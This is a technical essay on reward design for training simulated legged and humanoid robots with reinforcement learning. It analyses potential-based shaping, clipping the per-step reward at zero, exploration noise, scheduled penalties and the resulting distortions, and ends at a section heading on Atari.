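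F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A robot that moves to a better state gains, and it pays the gain back if it returns. Over an episode, the discounted shaping terms almost all cancel. The first step contributes +γ × Φ of the second state, and the second step contributes −γ × Φ of the same state. After n steps, all that remains is:

γⁿ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the episode ends in a terminal state, Φ is zero there by definition. If the episode never ends, γⁿ shrinks toward zero, and the first part vanishes as long as Φ is bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(first state), which does not depend on what the robot did. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind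 of shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, tested the method on a simulated MIT Humanoid that learned to run. It used the training framework from Rudin and colleagues and trained ten policies with each of three rewards. The first was a baseline of tracking terms and penalties. The second added direct rewards for an upright body, a set height and symmetrical legs. The third added the same three terms to the baseline as potentials.

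Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Its main benefit was that the weights needed less tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the results changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. At high weights, the direct rewards outweighed the rest of the reward. The reward for keeping the body upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. At the tuned weights, the policy trained with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the 0.60 target, while the one trained with potentials averaged 0.639.

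They made one change to the formula. Training was more stable when they set γ to 1 in the shaping term, while the learner still used 0.99 for the return. This gives up the exact guarantee, but the loss is small, as a little algebra shows:

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [0.99 × Φ(next) − Φ(current)] + 0.01 × Φ(next)

The part in brackets is correct potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct reward at one hundredth of the weight. At the tuned weights, the leftover reward for height is 0.01, compared with 2.0 for the direct version. This probably explains part of the tolerance to large weights, since the leftover direct reward stays weak even after a tenfold increase.

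### Why the guarantee fails inside the clip

LeggedGym-Ex adds up every term except the termination penalty before it clips the total, so a shaping term ends up inside the clip:

clipped reward = max(S + F, 0)

The guarantee depends on the robot paying back every gain in full. The clip can cancel part of the repayment, because it removes negative totals but leaves positive ones alone. Suppose a robot earns a raw sum of 0.1 per step whatever its height. It raises its body, which increases the potential from 0 to 0.5, and lowers it again on the next step:

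| | S | F | S + F | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body rises | 0.1 | +0.495 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Body sinks | 0.1 | −0.500 | −0.400 | 0 |
| Discounted total | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.595 |

Bobbing up and down earns 0.199 over the two steps without the clip, the same as keeping still, but 0.595 with it, about three times as much. The robot can repeat the movement indefinitely, so the clip brings back the problem of the circling cyclist.

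The clip does no harm if S is always large enough to offset the negative shaping terms. With a raw sum of 0.6 per step, the same movement would never bring the total down to zero. The guarantee might therefore hold in practice for a skilled walker, but not for a robot early in training, when raw sums are near or below zero. Jeon and colleagues don't state whether their program clipped the total.

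Adding the shaping term after the clip, as max(S, 0) + F, fixes this. The shaping terms then cancel, so the best policy is the same as for the clipped reward without shaping. That policy may still differ from the best policy for the plain weighted sum, because S is clipped.

Individual rewards can now be negative, but the incentive to fall does not return. The shaping term contributes −Φ(current state) in total whether the robot ends the episode now or continues. Continuing also adds clipped rewards, which are zero or more.

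This holds only if the program sets the potential to zero after a fall. If it calculates the potential of the fallen pose as it would for any other pose, a potential of 0.5 adds 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, to the reward on the last step. No later step subtracts this amount, so the shaping term becomes a bonus for falling.

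## How clipping changes the course of training

As a robot learns to walk, the raw reward total is negative on fewer time steps, so clipping sets fewer rewards to zero and penalties have more influence. Suppose a change in gait lowers the penalty total by the same small amount on every time step. The average clipped reward rises by that amount multiplied by the share of time steps with a positive raw total. It therefore rises by 10 per cent of the reduction in penalties when 90 per cent of time steps have a negative total, and by 95 per cent when only 5 per cent do. All rewards below are per time step, before multiplication by the step's duration of 0.02 seconds.

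### From rare rewards to a refined gait

At the start of training, most steps have a negative total reward, which clipping raises to zero. As a result, the clipped reward usually doesn't show which of two clumsy motions was worse.

The first rewards come mostly from slow commands. The base configuration that CASSI took from legged_gym draws forward and sideways speeds at random between −1 and 1 metre per second. A robot that stays roughly in place earns 0.70 for linear tracking at a commanded speed of 0.3 metres per second, but only 0.02 at 1 metre per second. With the slower command, the robot can have a positive total before it has learned to walk, provided it doesn't thrash too much. All the simulated robots share one policy, so learning from slow commands also changes how they respond to fast ones.

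Later, steps that combine good tracking with moderate motion begin to earn reward, and eventually most steps do. The same reduction of 0.2 in the penalty total has a different effect at each stage:

| Stage | Task reward | Penalty total | Clipped reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 1.6, then 1.4 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.9, then 0.7 | 0, then 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Late | 1.4 | 0.4, then 0.2 | 1.0, then 1.2 | 0.2 |

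In the late stage, the relative weights of the penalties shape the details of the gait. Rudin and colleagues found that their policies always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low. They had to tune the reward weights to get a policy they could use on the physical robot.

This sequence resembles a curriculum, a training plan that starts with easy tasks and adds harder ones. The timing depends on the robot's progress rather than a designer's schedule. As the robot improves, its total reward before clipping is above zero at more time steps, so the penalties have more influence.

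Rudin and colleagues combined their reward with a separate terrain curriculum. A robot moved to a harder level when it walked off the edge of its terrain tile, and moved back to an easier level if it covered less than half the distance its command required. Stairs and obstacles rose from 5 to 20 centimetres in height over the levels. After 500 policy updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, but they needed more training to climb stairs. By 1,000 updates, they had reached the hardest level on every type of terrain.

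A robot that has just moved up to higher stairs will probably stumble more and track its command less well, so its total reward before clipping will fall below zero on more timesteps. The clip then weakens the penalties for that robot while it learns the new movement, even if its total reward on flat ground has been above zero for hundreds of updates.

### Penalties matter from the start

Even early in training, penalties determine which steps earn any reward. Suppose two robots both have a task reward of 0.5. One moves moderately and has a penalty total of 0.3, so it earns 0.2. The other thrashes and has a penalty total of 0.7, so its total reward is negative and is clipped to zero. Without penalties, both would earn 0.5, and the reward would not favor the moderate motion.

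Clipping erases the difference between two steps' rewards only when neither raw sum is above zero. Otherwise the rewards still differ, though the clip may shrink the difference. For example, raw sums of 0.2 and −0.2 differ by 0.4, but the clipped rewards are 0.2 and 0, which differ by 0.2.

While the total reward is below zero, clipping hides small improvements in tracking as well as in smoothness. The early rewards therefore favour robots that already do reasonably well at both, so robots don't learn tracking first and smooth motion second.

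### Credit for actions on clipped steps

An action on a clipped step can still become more likely, because the learner judges it partly by what happens later. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic predicted. At each step it calculates an error:

error = reward + γ × (critic's prediction for the next state) − (critic's prediction for the current state)

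Suppose a step's clipped reward is zero, but the robot regains its balance, so the critic's prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.495 − 0.2 = +0.295, and the action becomes more likely. If the robot had lost its balance and the prediction had dropped to 0.1, the error would have been −0.101.

The advantage adds up these errors over the following steps. Rudin and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation, which multiplies each later error by another factor of γ × λ, or about 0.94 per step with λ = 0.95. A reward ten steps later counts for 54 per cent of its value, and one 23 steps later, at the end of a 24-step batch, counts for 24 per cent. Learning depends on these later rewards, and Rudin and colleagues found that the algorithm learned poorly with fewer than 25 consecutive steps per robot.

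Suppose a robot stumbles during training when the critic predicts zero everywhere. It takes ten steps to recover, and during those steps its total reward is negative, so clipping sets it to zero. The robot then earns 1 per step, or 0.02 after multiplication by the time step, for the remaining 14 steps of the batch. The first action of the recovery has an advantage of about 0.105. If the robot had fallen instead, the advantage would have been zero.

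Clipping hides how the robot recovered. Ten steps of violent flailing and ten steps of smooth correction all earn zero, so the two recoveries receive the same credit if they end in the same position. Training favors the smoother one only if it returns the robot to steps with positive reward sooner or leaves it in a better state.

### When exploration noise hides the reward

The learner explores by adding random noise to its actions, which can cause enough penalties to make rewards rare. The policy network outputs an average action for each joint, and the program draws the actual action from a bell curve around it. CASSI's base configuration starts with a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies actions by 0.5 to convert them into joint angles in radians, so at the start the noise typically moves each joint's target by about 29 degrees.

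The action-rate term penalises the squared difference between consecutive actions. If the average action stays constant, only the noise changes. Each draw has a variance of 1, so the difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2. The expected squared change over twelve joints is 12 × 2 = 24.

At the base configuration's weight of 0.01, the smoothness penalty subtracts an average of 0.24 per step. The average penalty reaches 1.5, the most a robot can earn from perfect tracking, at a weight of 0.0625. A designer who raises the weight tenfold to 0.1 to get smoother motion would increase the average penalty to 2.4. The total reward before clipping would then be negative on most steps, even without any other penalty.

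The noise varies from step to step, so some steps still earn a reward. The following shares come from the exact distribution of the squared change, with no other penalties:

| Task reward | Steps above the floor at weight 0.01 | Steps above the floor at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | almost 100% | 18% |
| 1.0 | almost 100% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 0.24 | 55% | 0.004% |
| 0.027 | 0.007% | practically none |

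The last row shows the motionless robot from the earlier example, with errors of 1 metre per second and 1 radian per second. It earns almost nothing at either weight. At the lower weight, a modest improvement in tracking is enough to raise the total reward above zero on many steps. At the higher weight, even a robot that tracks its command perfectly earns an average of only 0.06 per step, compared with 1.26 at the lower weight.

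Learning can continue even when rewards are rare. If every robot had a task reward of 0.5 at the higher weight, a batch of 98,304 steps would contain about 180 rewarded steps. The noise happened to change little on those steps, so rewarding them pushes training toward less noise. Training can adjust the noise's standard deviation, and as it falls, more steps have a total reward above zero.

Learning can stall when a batch contains almost no rewarded steps. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. This amplifies the signal from a few rewarded steps, but if there are none, it amplifies the critic's random errors. The base configuration also adds a small bonus for varied actions. If no reward opposes this bonus, it tends to increase the noise in the actions, which increases the action-rate penalty and pushes the total reward before clipping further below zero.

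Without the clip, smaller action changes would increase the total reward on every step, but the learner would also have an incentive to fall. At a weight of 0.1, the robot may therefore stall if the designer keeps the clip, or fall if the designer removes it.

Starting with less noise may help, because the penalty depends on the square of the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Average cost at weight 0.01 | Average cost at weight 0.1 |
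|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 2.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Halving the initial noise lowers the penalty at the higher weight to 0.6, so the total reward can be positive, but the robot then explores a narrower range of movements.

The effect of the penalty also depends on how much task reward is available. *Light-Loco-Parkour* uses an action-rate weight of 0.1 for a humanoid with 21 joints. A standard deviation of 1 would give a penalty of 42 × 0.1 = 4.2 per step, but the positive terms can add up to 6.6, so a robot that tracks well could offset this penalty. One of those terms gives 1.5 whenever the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The designers added it because robots tended to stop in front of difficult obstacles, but such a loose reward would also keep the total above a floor at zero on more of the imperfect steps.

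The noise calculation also helps interpret the action-rate weight of 0.25 in Rudin and colleagues' paper. With joint targets in radians and the 0.5 conversion factor, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives an expected squared change of 6. If the program doesn't divide by the time step, the penalty is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, the same as the reward for perfect tracking. If it does divide, as the paper's formula implies, the penalty is 3,750. Training could hardly have started under that penalty unless the initial noise was about fifty times smaller, so the code probably used the change per step.

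A designer can recognise a stall in LeggedGym-Ex's training logs, which contain the unclipped reward terms. If the mean reward stays near zero while the action-rate penalty is larger than the tracking rewards, noise is a likely cause.

### Scheduled penalty weights

Designers can also introduce penalties gradually by multiplying them by a factor that rises during training. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues used such a schedule in 2019 to train ANYmal. After each update, their program raised the factor to a power slightly below 1, which moves any number between 0 and 1 closer to 1. With an exponent of 0.997, for example, a factor that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000.

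A schedule weakens the penalties but leaves the task reward intact. Suppose a clumsy robot has a penalty total of 0.5 and improves its task reward from 0.1 to 0.3:

| Reward | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full linear sum | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clipped sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties multiplied by 0.1, no clip | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The schedule and the full linear sum both reward the whole improvement, but only the schedule keeps the total positive. With the clip, the reward stays at zero despite the improvement because the step's total before clipping is still negative. A schedule can therefore give more guidance than the clip when a robot's tracking is very poor.

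However, a schedule removes the incentive to fall only if the factor starts small enough. The untrained robot from the earlier nine-term example had a task reward of 0.027 and a penalty total of 1.584, so the factor would have to start below 0.017 for the total reward to be positive. The designer must also choose how fast the factor rises, because if it rises faster than the robot improves, the total becomes negative again and the incentive to fall returns.

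Some programs tie the schedule to performance instead of a fixed number of updates. They can raise the penalty factor while episodes are long and lower it when robots start falling early. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* used a similar trigger for an extra reward for moving toward the target. It removed this reward once the main task reward reached half its maximum, so the extra reward guided early exploration without affecting the final objective.

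Once a scheduled factor reaches its final value of 1, the learner maximises the full linear sum. The clip, however, applies throughout training, and its effect depends on what the robot is doing, such as recovering from a push. Rudin and colleagues pushed their simulated robots every 10 seconds, changing the body's velocity by up to 1 metre per second both forward and sideways. For a robot that was following its command exactly, the largest push reduces the linear tracking reward from 1 to 0.0003. Even with perfect turning, its task reward is then about 0.5.

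If the penalties during the recovery total 2 for one step, the full linear sum for that step is −1.5. With the clip, the penalties lower the reward by only 0.5, from 0.5 to zero. Training on a completed schedule therefore favors gentle recoveries more than training with the clip does. The clip leaves the robot freer to use forceful movements to avoid a fall, but those movements may strain the hardware.

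A designer can clip the total reward and also raise the penalty factor during training, as *Shape Your Body* does. If the penalty factor rises faster than the robot improves, the clip keeps the total reward from going negative, so the robot doesn't gain reward by falling to end the episode early.

*Advanced Skills* separates the task from the quality of motion by giving the robot its main reward only during the last second of each six-second episode, according to its distance from the target. The robot can choose its own path and gait as long as it arrives in time, so reducing the penalties need not reduce the main reward. In velocity tracking, by contrast, the robot often has to give up some tracking accuracy to move more gently.

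Clipping the reward at every step would defeat this design. The main reward is zero for the first five seconds, so once the extra exploration reward is gone, any penalty during that time would make the total negative, and clipping would raise it back to zero. The penalties would then have no effect for most of the episode. The delayed walking described earlier shows that the learner did receive negative rewards in this experiment.

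### Experimental evidence

The arithmetic shows what reward the learner receives, but not how much the clip speeds up or slows down training. Measuring that requires training otherwise identical policies with and without the clip. Rudin and colleagues made this comparison for bootstrapping at time-outs, but not for the clip. *Light-Loco-Parkour* tested its system by removing components one at a time, such as the policy's memory and the additional reference motions, but did not vary a reward floor.

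The best related experiments, on the pendulums and simulated walkers described earlier, show that learning algorithms learn to fail early when negative rewards make that score higher than continuing. This supports the reason for the clip, but the experiments didn't test the clip itself, and a pendulum has far fewer ways to move than a robot with twelve joints.

Developers' experience is weaker evidence. The comment in CASSI's code that clipping avoids early termination problems suggests that programmers had encountered them, but it includes no measurements. Successful training with the clip shows that robots can learn under it, but not that the clip was necessary, because the same projects also chose their penalty weights, initial noise and terrain to make training work.

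A useful experiment would vary the action-rate weight as well as the clip. At a weight of 0.01 and an initial standard deviation of 1, the noise calculation predicts that a clipped policy can start learning from steps with moderate tracking. At a weight of 0.1, it predicts that the clipped policy will learn only after a long delay or will stall, and lowering the initial standard deviation to 0.5 should shorten the delay or stall. Without the clip, early falls should become more common as the action-rate weight rises, unless a termination penalty offsets the incentive to fall.

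An experiment that compares training with and without the clip should measure falls, tracking errors, torques and joint accelerations, because the same movements can earn a higher mean reward with the clip on. It should also log the total reward before clipping for both versions.

The terrain would have to stay the same for every policy. When Rudin and colleagues compared different numbers of simulated robots, they switched off the terrain curriculum because a better policy would have moved to harder ground and received less reward. They averaged five training runs for each setting. Repeated runs would matter here too, because in *Advanced Skills*, where the main reward was rare, changing the random seed was sometimes enough to make training fail.

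## Trade-offs among penalties that the clipped reward cannot express

The weights in a plain weighted sum set exchange rates between penalties. In MushroomRL's A1 task, one leg contact, a joint angle 0.1 radians past its limit, and 5,000 extra units of squared torque each subtract 1 from the reward. A designer who picks these weights treats the three as equally bad, whatever else the robot is doing. With the clip on, these rates hold only while the step's total stays above zero. Unless stated otherwise, the rewards below are not multiplied by the 0.02-second time step.

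### Exchange rates near and below zero

Suppose the robot already has some penalties on a step and then incurs one more violation. The cost of that violation depends on the raw sum before it happens:

| Additional violation | Cost in the plain sum | Clipped, raw sum was 0.3 | Clipped, raw sum was −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint 0.01 rad past its limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Joint 0.1 rad past its limit | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
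| One leg contact | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Four leg contacts | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the raw sum is 0.3 before a contact, the contact lowers the clipped reward by as much as 0.03 radians of joint excess would, instead of 0.1, and four contacts lower it no more than one. If the raw sum is already negative, further penalties don't change the clipped reward, so it can't weigh one against another. A robot that could avoid a hard knock on the shin by using slightly more torque then gets no guidance from that step's reward, although the choice may still affect its rewards on later steps.

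Raising the contact weight doesn't help, because a contact already reduces the step's reward to zero. Lowering all the penalty weights helps because more steps stay above zero, but it also weakens every penalty relative to tracking. Raising the tracking weights has the same drawback. *Shape Your Body* gives its two tracking terms weights of 2 and 1, twice those in the A1 task, and keeps the same weight on vertical velocity. A body that tracks perfectly can therefore bounce at 1.2 metres per second before that penalty cancels the tracking reward, compared with 0.87 on the A1. However, the penalty for a given bounce is half as large relative to the tracking reward.

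### A collision penalty of 100

The cap matters most for events that a designer considers much worse than poor tracking. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, trained the four-legged Go1 to run among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. Their reward subtracts 100 for an undesired collision, which is any contact on the body, thighs or calves, or a foot hitting something sideways. They trained an agile policy that runs to a goal and a recovery policy that takes over when a separate network predicts trouble. The recovery policy follows a velocity command chosen to keep the robot clear of obstacles.

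For most of an episode, which lasts 7 to 9 seconds, the agile policy can earn only a reward for speed: 10 times its forward speed divided by 4.5 metres per second. The rewards for having reached the goal begin two seconds before the end, and bring the maximum to 115 in the final second. The recovery policy earns up to 10 for matching its commanded velocity and 5 for staying alive. If the program clipped these totals at zero, a collision would cost at most the following:

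| Situation | Task reward | Cost in the plain sum | Highest possible cost with the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy, running at 3.1 m/s | 6.9 | 100 | 6.9 |
| Agile policy, standing at the goal in the final second | 115 | 100 | 100 |
| Recovery policy, matching its command | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| Recovery policy, 1.6 m/s too fast | 5 | 100 | 5 |

The penalty would keep its full force only for a robot that had already arrived. It would lose 93 per cent of that force at top speed and be weakest at the start of an emergency stop. In training, the recovery policy starts at forward speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second but receives commands of at most 1.5, so it often begins far from its commanded velocity and earns almost nothing for tracking. A collision could then reduce its reward by only the 5 it earns for staying alive, even though the policy's purpose is to prevent collisions.

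The paper defines the reward as a plain sum, in which the 100 counts in full. But He and colleagues built their code on legged_gym, and descendants such as LeggedGym-Ex turn clipping on by default, so anyone who reuses the reward should check the clip setting first. Another term suggests that the designers did not intend to clip the reward. It subtracts 20 when the robot stands still, far from the goal and facing away from it. Such a robot gets no positive reward until the last two seconds, so until then clipping would cancel the entire penalty.

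The cap limits only the direct penalty for an event. If a collision knocks the robot over, the robot also loses all later rewards, which at a discount factor of 0.99 can be worth about 100 steps of reward. The clipped reward can therefore discourage a collision that ends in a fall quite strongly, but it can't discourage one as strongly if the robot stays upright, even if that collision breaks a sensor or hurts a bystander.

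A designer could subtract the collision penalty after the clip, where LeggedGym-Ex subtracts its termination penalty, so that the full penalty of 100 would count. But the reward could then be negative again on ordinary steps, and a robot likely to keep colliding could improve its return by falling, which ends the episode.

### Why concentrated violations score higher

Clipping can also reverse the ranking of two gaits. Compare two policies that track their commands equally well:

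| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty total | 0.4 at every step | alternates between 0 and 1.5 |
| Average penalty total | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Average raw sum | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| Clipped reward | 0.1 at every step | alternates between 0.5 and 0 |
| Average clipped reward | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Policy B incurs almost twice the penalties of Policy A but earns two and a half times the clipped reward. On its violent steps, only 0.5 of the 1.5 penalty reduces the reward, because the total is clipped at zero. On the steps in between, it keeps its whole task reward, which Policy A never does.

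A designer who watched Policy B's jerky motion would probably raise the penalty weights. That makes matters worse, as multiplying all the penalties by a common factor shows:

| Factor on the penalties | Average clipped reward, A | Average clipped reward, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 or more | 0 | 0.25 |

Heavier penalties reduce the smooth gait's reward but don't change the jerky gait's. The smooth gait scores higher only if the designer lowers the penalty weights to less than 0.625 of their original values. In the unclipped sum, Policy A scores higher at every scaling factor.

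The reversal happens because the clipped reward, max(S, 0), is a convex function of S. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, so a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. For any convex function, the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output for the average input (Jensen's inequality). Policy B's raw sums average −0.25, which would clip to zero, but its clipped rewards average 0.25. Among gaits with the same average raw sum, those whose sums cross zero therefore score higher than those whose sums stay on one side of it.

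In terms of penalties, a step with a task reward of 0.5 charges the robot in full for the first 0.5 of penalties and nothing for the rest. The cheapest way to incur a given amount is to incur it all at once. The next table keeps the average penalty at 0.4 and the task reward at 0.5, and concentrates the penalties in fewer and fewer steps:

| Steps with penalties | Penalty total on each | Average clipped reward |
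|---|---|---|
| every step | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 0.495 |

The unclipped total reward averages 0.1 in every row, but with clipping, a gait with one very large violation every two seconds receives almost as much reward as a gait with none.

### Torque peaks and impacts

Most penalties are squared quantities, which works against this effect. Suppose a joint has to deliver a certain total push, measured as torque multiplied by time. It can apply a constant torque, with a penalty of c per step, or twice that torque on every other step and none in between. Doubling the torque quadruples the penalty, so the pulsed version has a penalty of 4c on half the steps, or 2c on average, and the plain sum always favours the constant torque.

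With the clip, the constant torque gives a reward of P − c per step. If 4c is at least P, the pulsed torque gives P on half the steps and zero on the rest, an average of P/2. Pulsing therefore gives a higher reward once c exceeds half the task reward. With the A1 weights and no other penalties, c reaches that level at a constant torque of about 17.7 newton-metres on each of the twelve joints for a robot that tracks perfectly, and at 10.2 newton-metres for one with a task reward of 0.5.

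When a robot walks gently and follows its command, the squared penalties discourage torque peaks. Clipping starts to favour peaks when the robot works hard or tracks badly, as it would on steep stairs or after a push. Whether a trained robot exploits this depends on the hardware and the physics, since motors have torque limits and pulsed torques may shake the body enough to spoil the tracking.

Impacts pose a similar problem, because the harm usually grows faster than the force. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car hitting an obstacle, where the risk of injury rises non-linearly with the force and many light impacts don't add up to one severe one. To reflect this in a walking robot's reward, a designer would make the penalty rise more and more steeply with force, but the clip makes its effect level off. Once a landing is hard enough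 to cancel the step's task reward, landing twice as hard doesn't lower the reward any further.

Even without clipping, a linear sum can describe wear poorly. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) discuss wind turbines, whose operators want power but also want to limit the stress that shortens component life. Operators often combine power and load in a linear sum, but Hayes and colleagues expect the operators' real preferences to be non-linear, in which case a linear sum leads to worse control. If the damage to a robot's gears also grows faster than the load, a linear sum undercounts peak loads, and clipping undercounts them further.

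### Totals and coincidences

Wind-turbine control belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward terms as separate numbers and combines them with a utility function. If that function is a weighted sum, a policy's score is

w₁ × (expected total of term 1) + w₂ × (expected total of term 2) + …

where each total is discounted over the episode. Two policies with the same totals must tie, even if their penalties fall at quite different moments.

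The clipped reward also depends on which values occur on the same step. Suppose two gaits alternate between a task reward of 1.4 and one of 0.2, and between a penalty total of 0.6 and one of 0.1. They differ only in which penalty goes with which task reward:

| | Raw sum, good tracking | Raw sum, poor tracking | Average raw sum | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough while tracking well | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
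| Rough while tracking badly | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Clipping gives a higher reward to the gait that is rough when it tracks badly. A plain weighted sum cannot produce this preference with any choice of weights, because the totals are identical. Some designers may want the preference because it gives a stumbling robot room to recover, but they cannot get it from clipping without also getting the preference for concentrated violations.

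The stage at which a non-linear utility function is applied also matters. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two standard choices. One applies the function to a policy's average totals over many episodes, which suits someone who cares about long-run performance. The other applies it to each episode's totals and then averages the results, which suits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Mertens and colleagues add a third, returns of scalarised rewards, which applies the function at every time step and then sums the results. The clip is an example of this third choice. All three choices lead to the same best policy if the function is linear, but the best policies can differ if it isn't.

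For the two gaits compared earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99, the choice of stage decides the winner:

| Where the floor at zero acts | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| on each time step | 10 | 25 |
| on each episode's return | 10 | 0 |
| on the average return over many episodes | 10 | 0 |

Mertens and colleagues demonstrated such a difference with a simulated work schedule. Three employees of differing skill shared three tasks, each of which exposed them to a toxic substance. Utility fell sharply above a dose of about 25 a day or 400 a month. When the program applied the daily limit at each step, it learned to leave the employees on the same tasks. When it applied the monthly limit to each 30-day episode, it learned to rotate them, which kept everyone's monthly dose near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. When it applied the monthly limit to the average over many months,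 it protected the two more skilled employees at the expense of the third. Mertens and colleagues trained each version only three times, on an invented problem, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't measure how large such differences are for robots.

Clipping the whole episode's return at zero would rank the two gaits correctly, but it would not solve the original problem. A robot that had collected 5 and expected to lose another 3 would end with 5 if it fell immediately and 2 if it carried on. Learning would also be harder, because a critic relies on splitting the return into the next reward and everything after it, and Hayes and colleagues point out that a non-linear function of the whole return can't be split in this way. Clipping the reward at each step avoids that difficulty because the result is still an ordinary reward.

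### What any single reward can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves two limits that apply to every formula for combining several terms into one number per step, not only to clipping. The paper considers rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The clipped reward is of this type as long as the state includes what the penalties need, such as the previous action.

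Their first theorem concerns rankings of policies that depend only on the expected total of each term. If any reward of this type reproduces such a ranking, a weighted sum of the terms does too. So if a designer cares only about totals, such as energy used or collisions per episode, clipping doesn't let them express any ranking that a weighted sum can't.

A designer may want the best possible tracking among policies whose expected number of collisions stays below a limit. Or the designer may put collisions first and use tracking only to choose among policies that collide equally often. Skalse and Abate showed that no single reward can express either of these common preferences, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. Both preferences require algorithms that handle the terms separately. The code from He and colleagues includes one such algorithm, a version of PPO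 with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the program adjusts during training to enforce a limit.

The other theorem concerns two rewards that rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. No non-linear floor, hard or soft, can therefore preserve the plain sum's full ranking. The theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including many that are physically impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that in some environments other transformations can preserve the ranking of the possible sequences, but finding them takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant not to require.

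### How much a robot loses if it rarely drops below zero

Defenders of the clip can reply that these distortions need negative raw sums, and a trained robot may seldom have any. This reply has a precise form. For a policy π, let

- R(π) be the expected discounted total of S, its return under the plain sum
- K(π) be the expected discounted total of max(S, 0), its clipped return
- L(π) be the expected discounted total of max(−S, 0), the net penalty that the clip removes

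Since max(S, 0) = S + max(−S, 0) on every step, K(π) = R(π) + L(π), and L(π) is never negative. Now let π* be a policy with the highest possible clipped return. For any other policy π:

R(π) ≤ K(π) ≤ K(π*) = R(π*) + L(π*)

The first inequality holds because clipping never lowers a reward, and the next because π* is the best policy under the clipped reward. Comparing the two ends gives

R(π) − R(π*) ≤ L(π*)

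Therefore, no policy can beat π* on the plain sum by more than the discounted amount the clip removes along π*'s trajectories. If π* never has a negative raw sum, L(π*) is zero, and π* is also the best policy for the plain sum. A termination penalty added after the clip doesn't affect the proof, because it changes R and K by the same amount.

The other policies in this comparison include those that fall over at once. If the best policy under the clipped reward never has a negative reward before clipping, then falling was never the best behaviour under the plain sum. It was only a local optimum where training could get stuck, and clipping removed it without changing which policy is best.

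Policies A and B are an example in which L is large. If they were the only two available, B would be the best policy under the clipped reward. The clip removes 1.0 from B's penalty on every other step, so L(B) is 49.7. B's plain return is −24.6 and A's is 10, so choosing B lowers the plain return by 34.6, which is within the bound.

The bound is useful because a designer can estimate it by running the trained robot, without knowing the best policy for the plain sum. At a discount factor of 0.99, L is roughly 100 times the clipped share times the average depth below zero on those steps. The next table assumes a walker that earns 0.026 on all its other steps, this time after multiplication by the time step:

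| Clipped share | Average raw sum on those steps | Plain return | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.01 | 2.53 | 0.02 |
| 20% | −0.03 | 1.48 | 0.60 |

At 2 per cent, even a perfect optimiser of the plain sum could improve the return by less than 1 per cent, but at 20 per cent the improvement might reach 41 per cent. These are worst cases, so the real loss could be much smaller. Like the clipped share, L can differ widely between terrains, so it makes sense to estimate it separately for each terrain and for the seconds after a push.

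The proof also assumes that training found the best clipped policy. If training fell short by ε, the bound becomes L + ε, and nobody knows ε for a walking robot. Skalse and Abate make a related point when they define a task as a ranking of all policies instead of a single best one. Training in robotics rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank mediocre ones correctly. Policies A and B are both mediocre, with a task reward of 0.5 out of a possible 1.5 on the A1. If training settles on B, it may never reach the better gaits for which the two rewards agree.

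A small L also doesn't guarantee that the hardware is safe. If the raw sum falls to −50 once in 10,000 steps, that adds only about 0.01 to L after multiplication by the time step. The unclipped sum would barely have discouraged that event either, because rare peaks have little effect on its average.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

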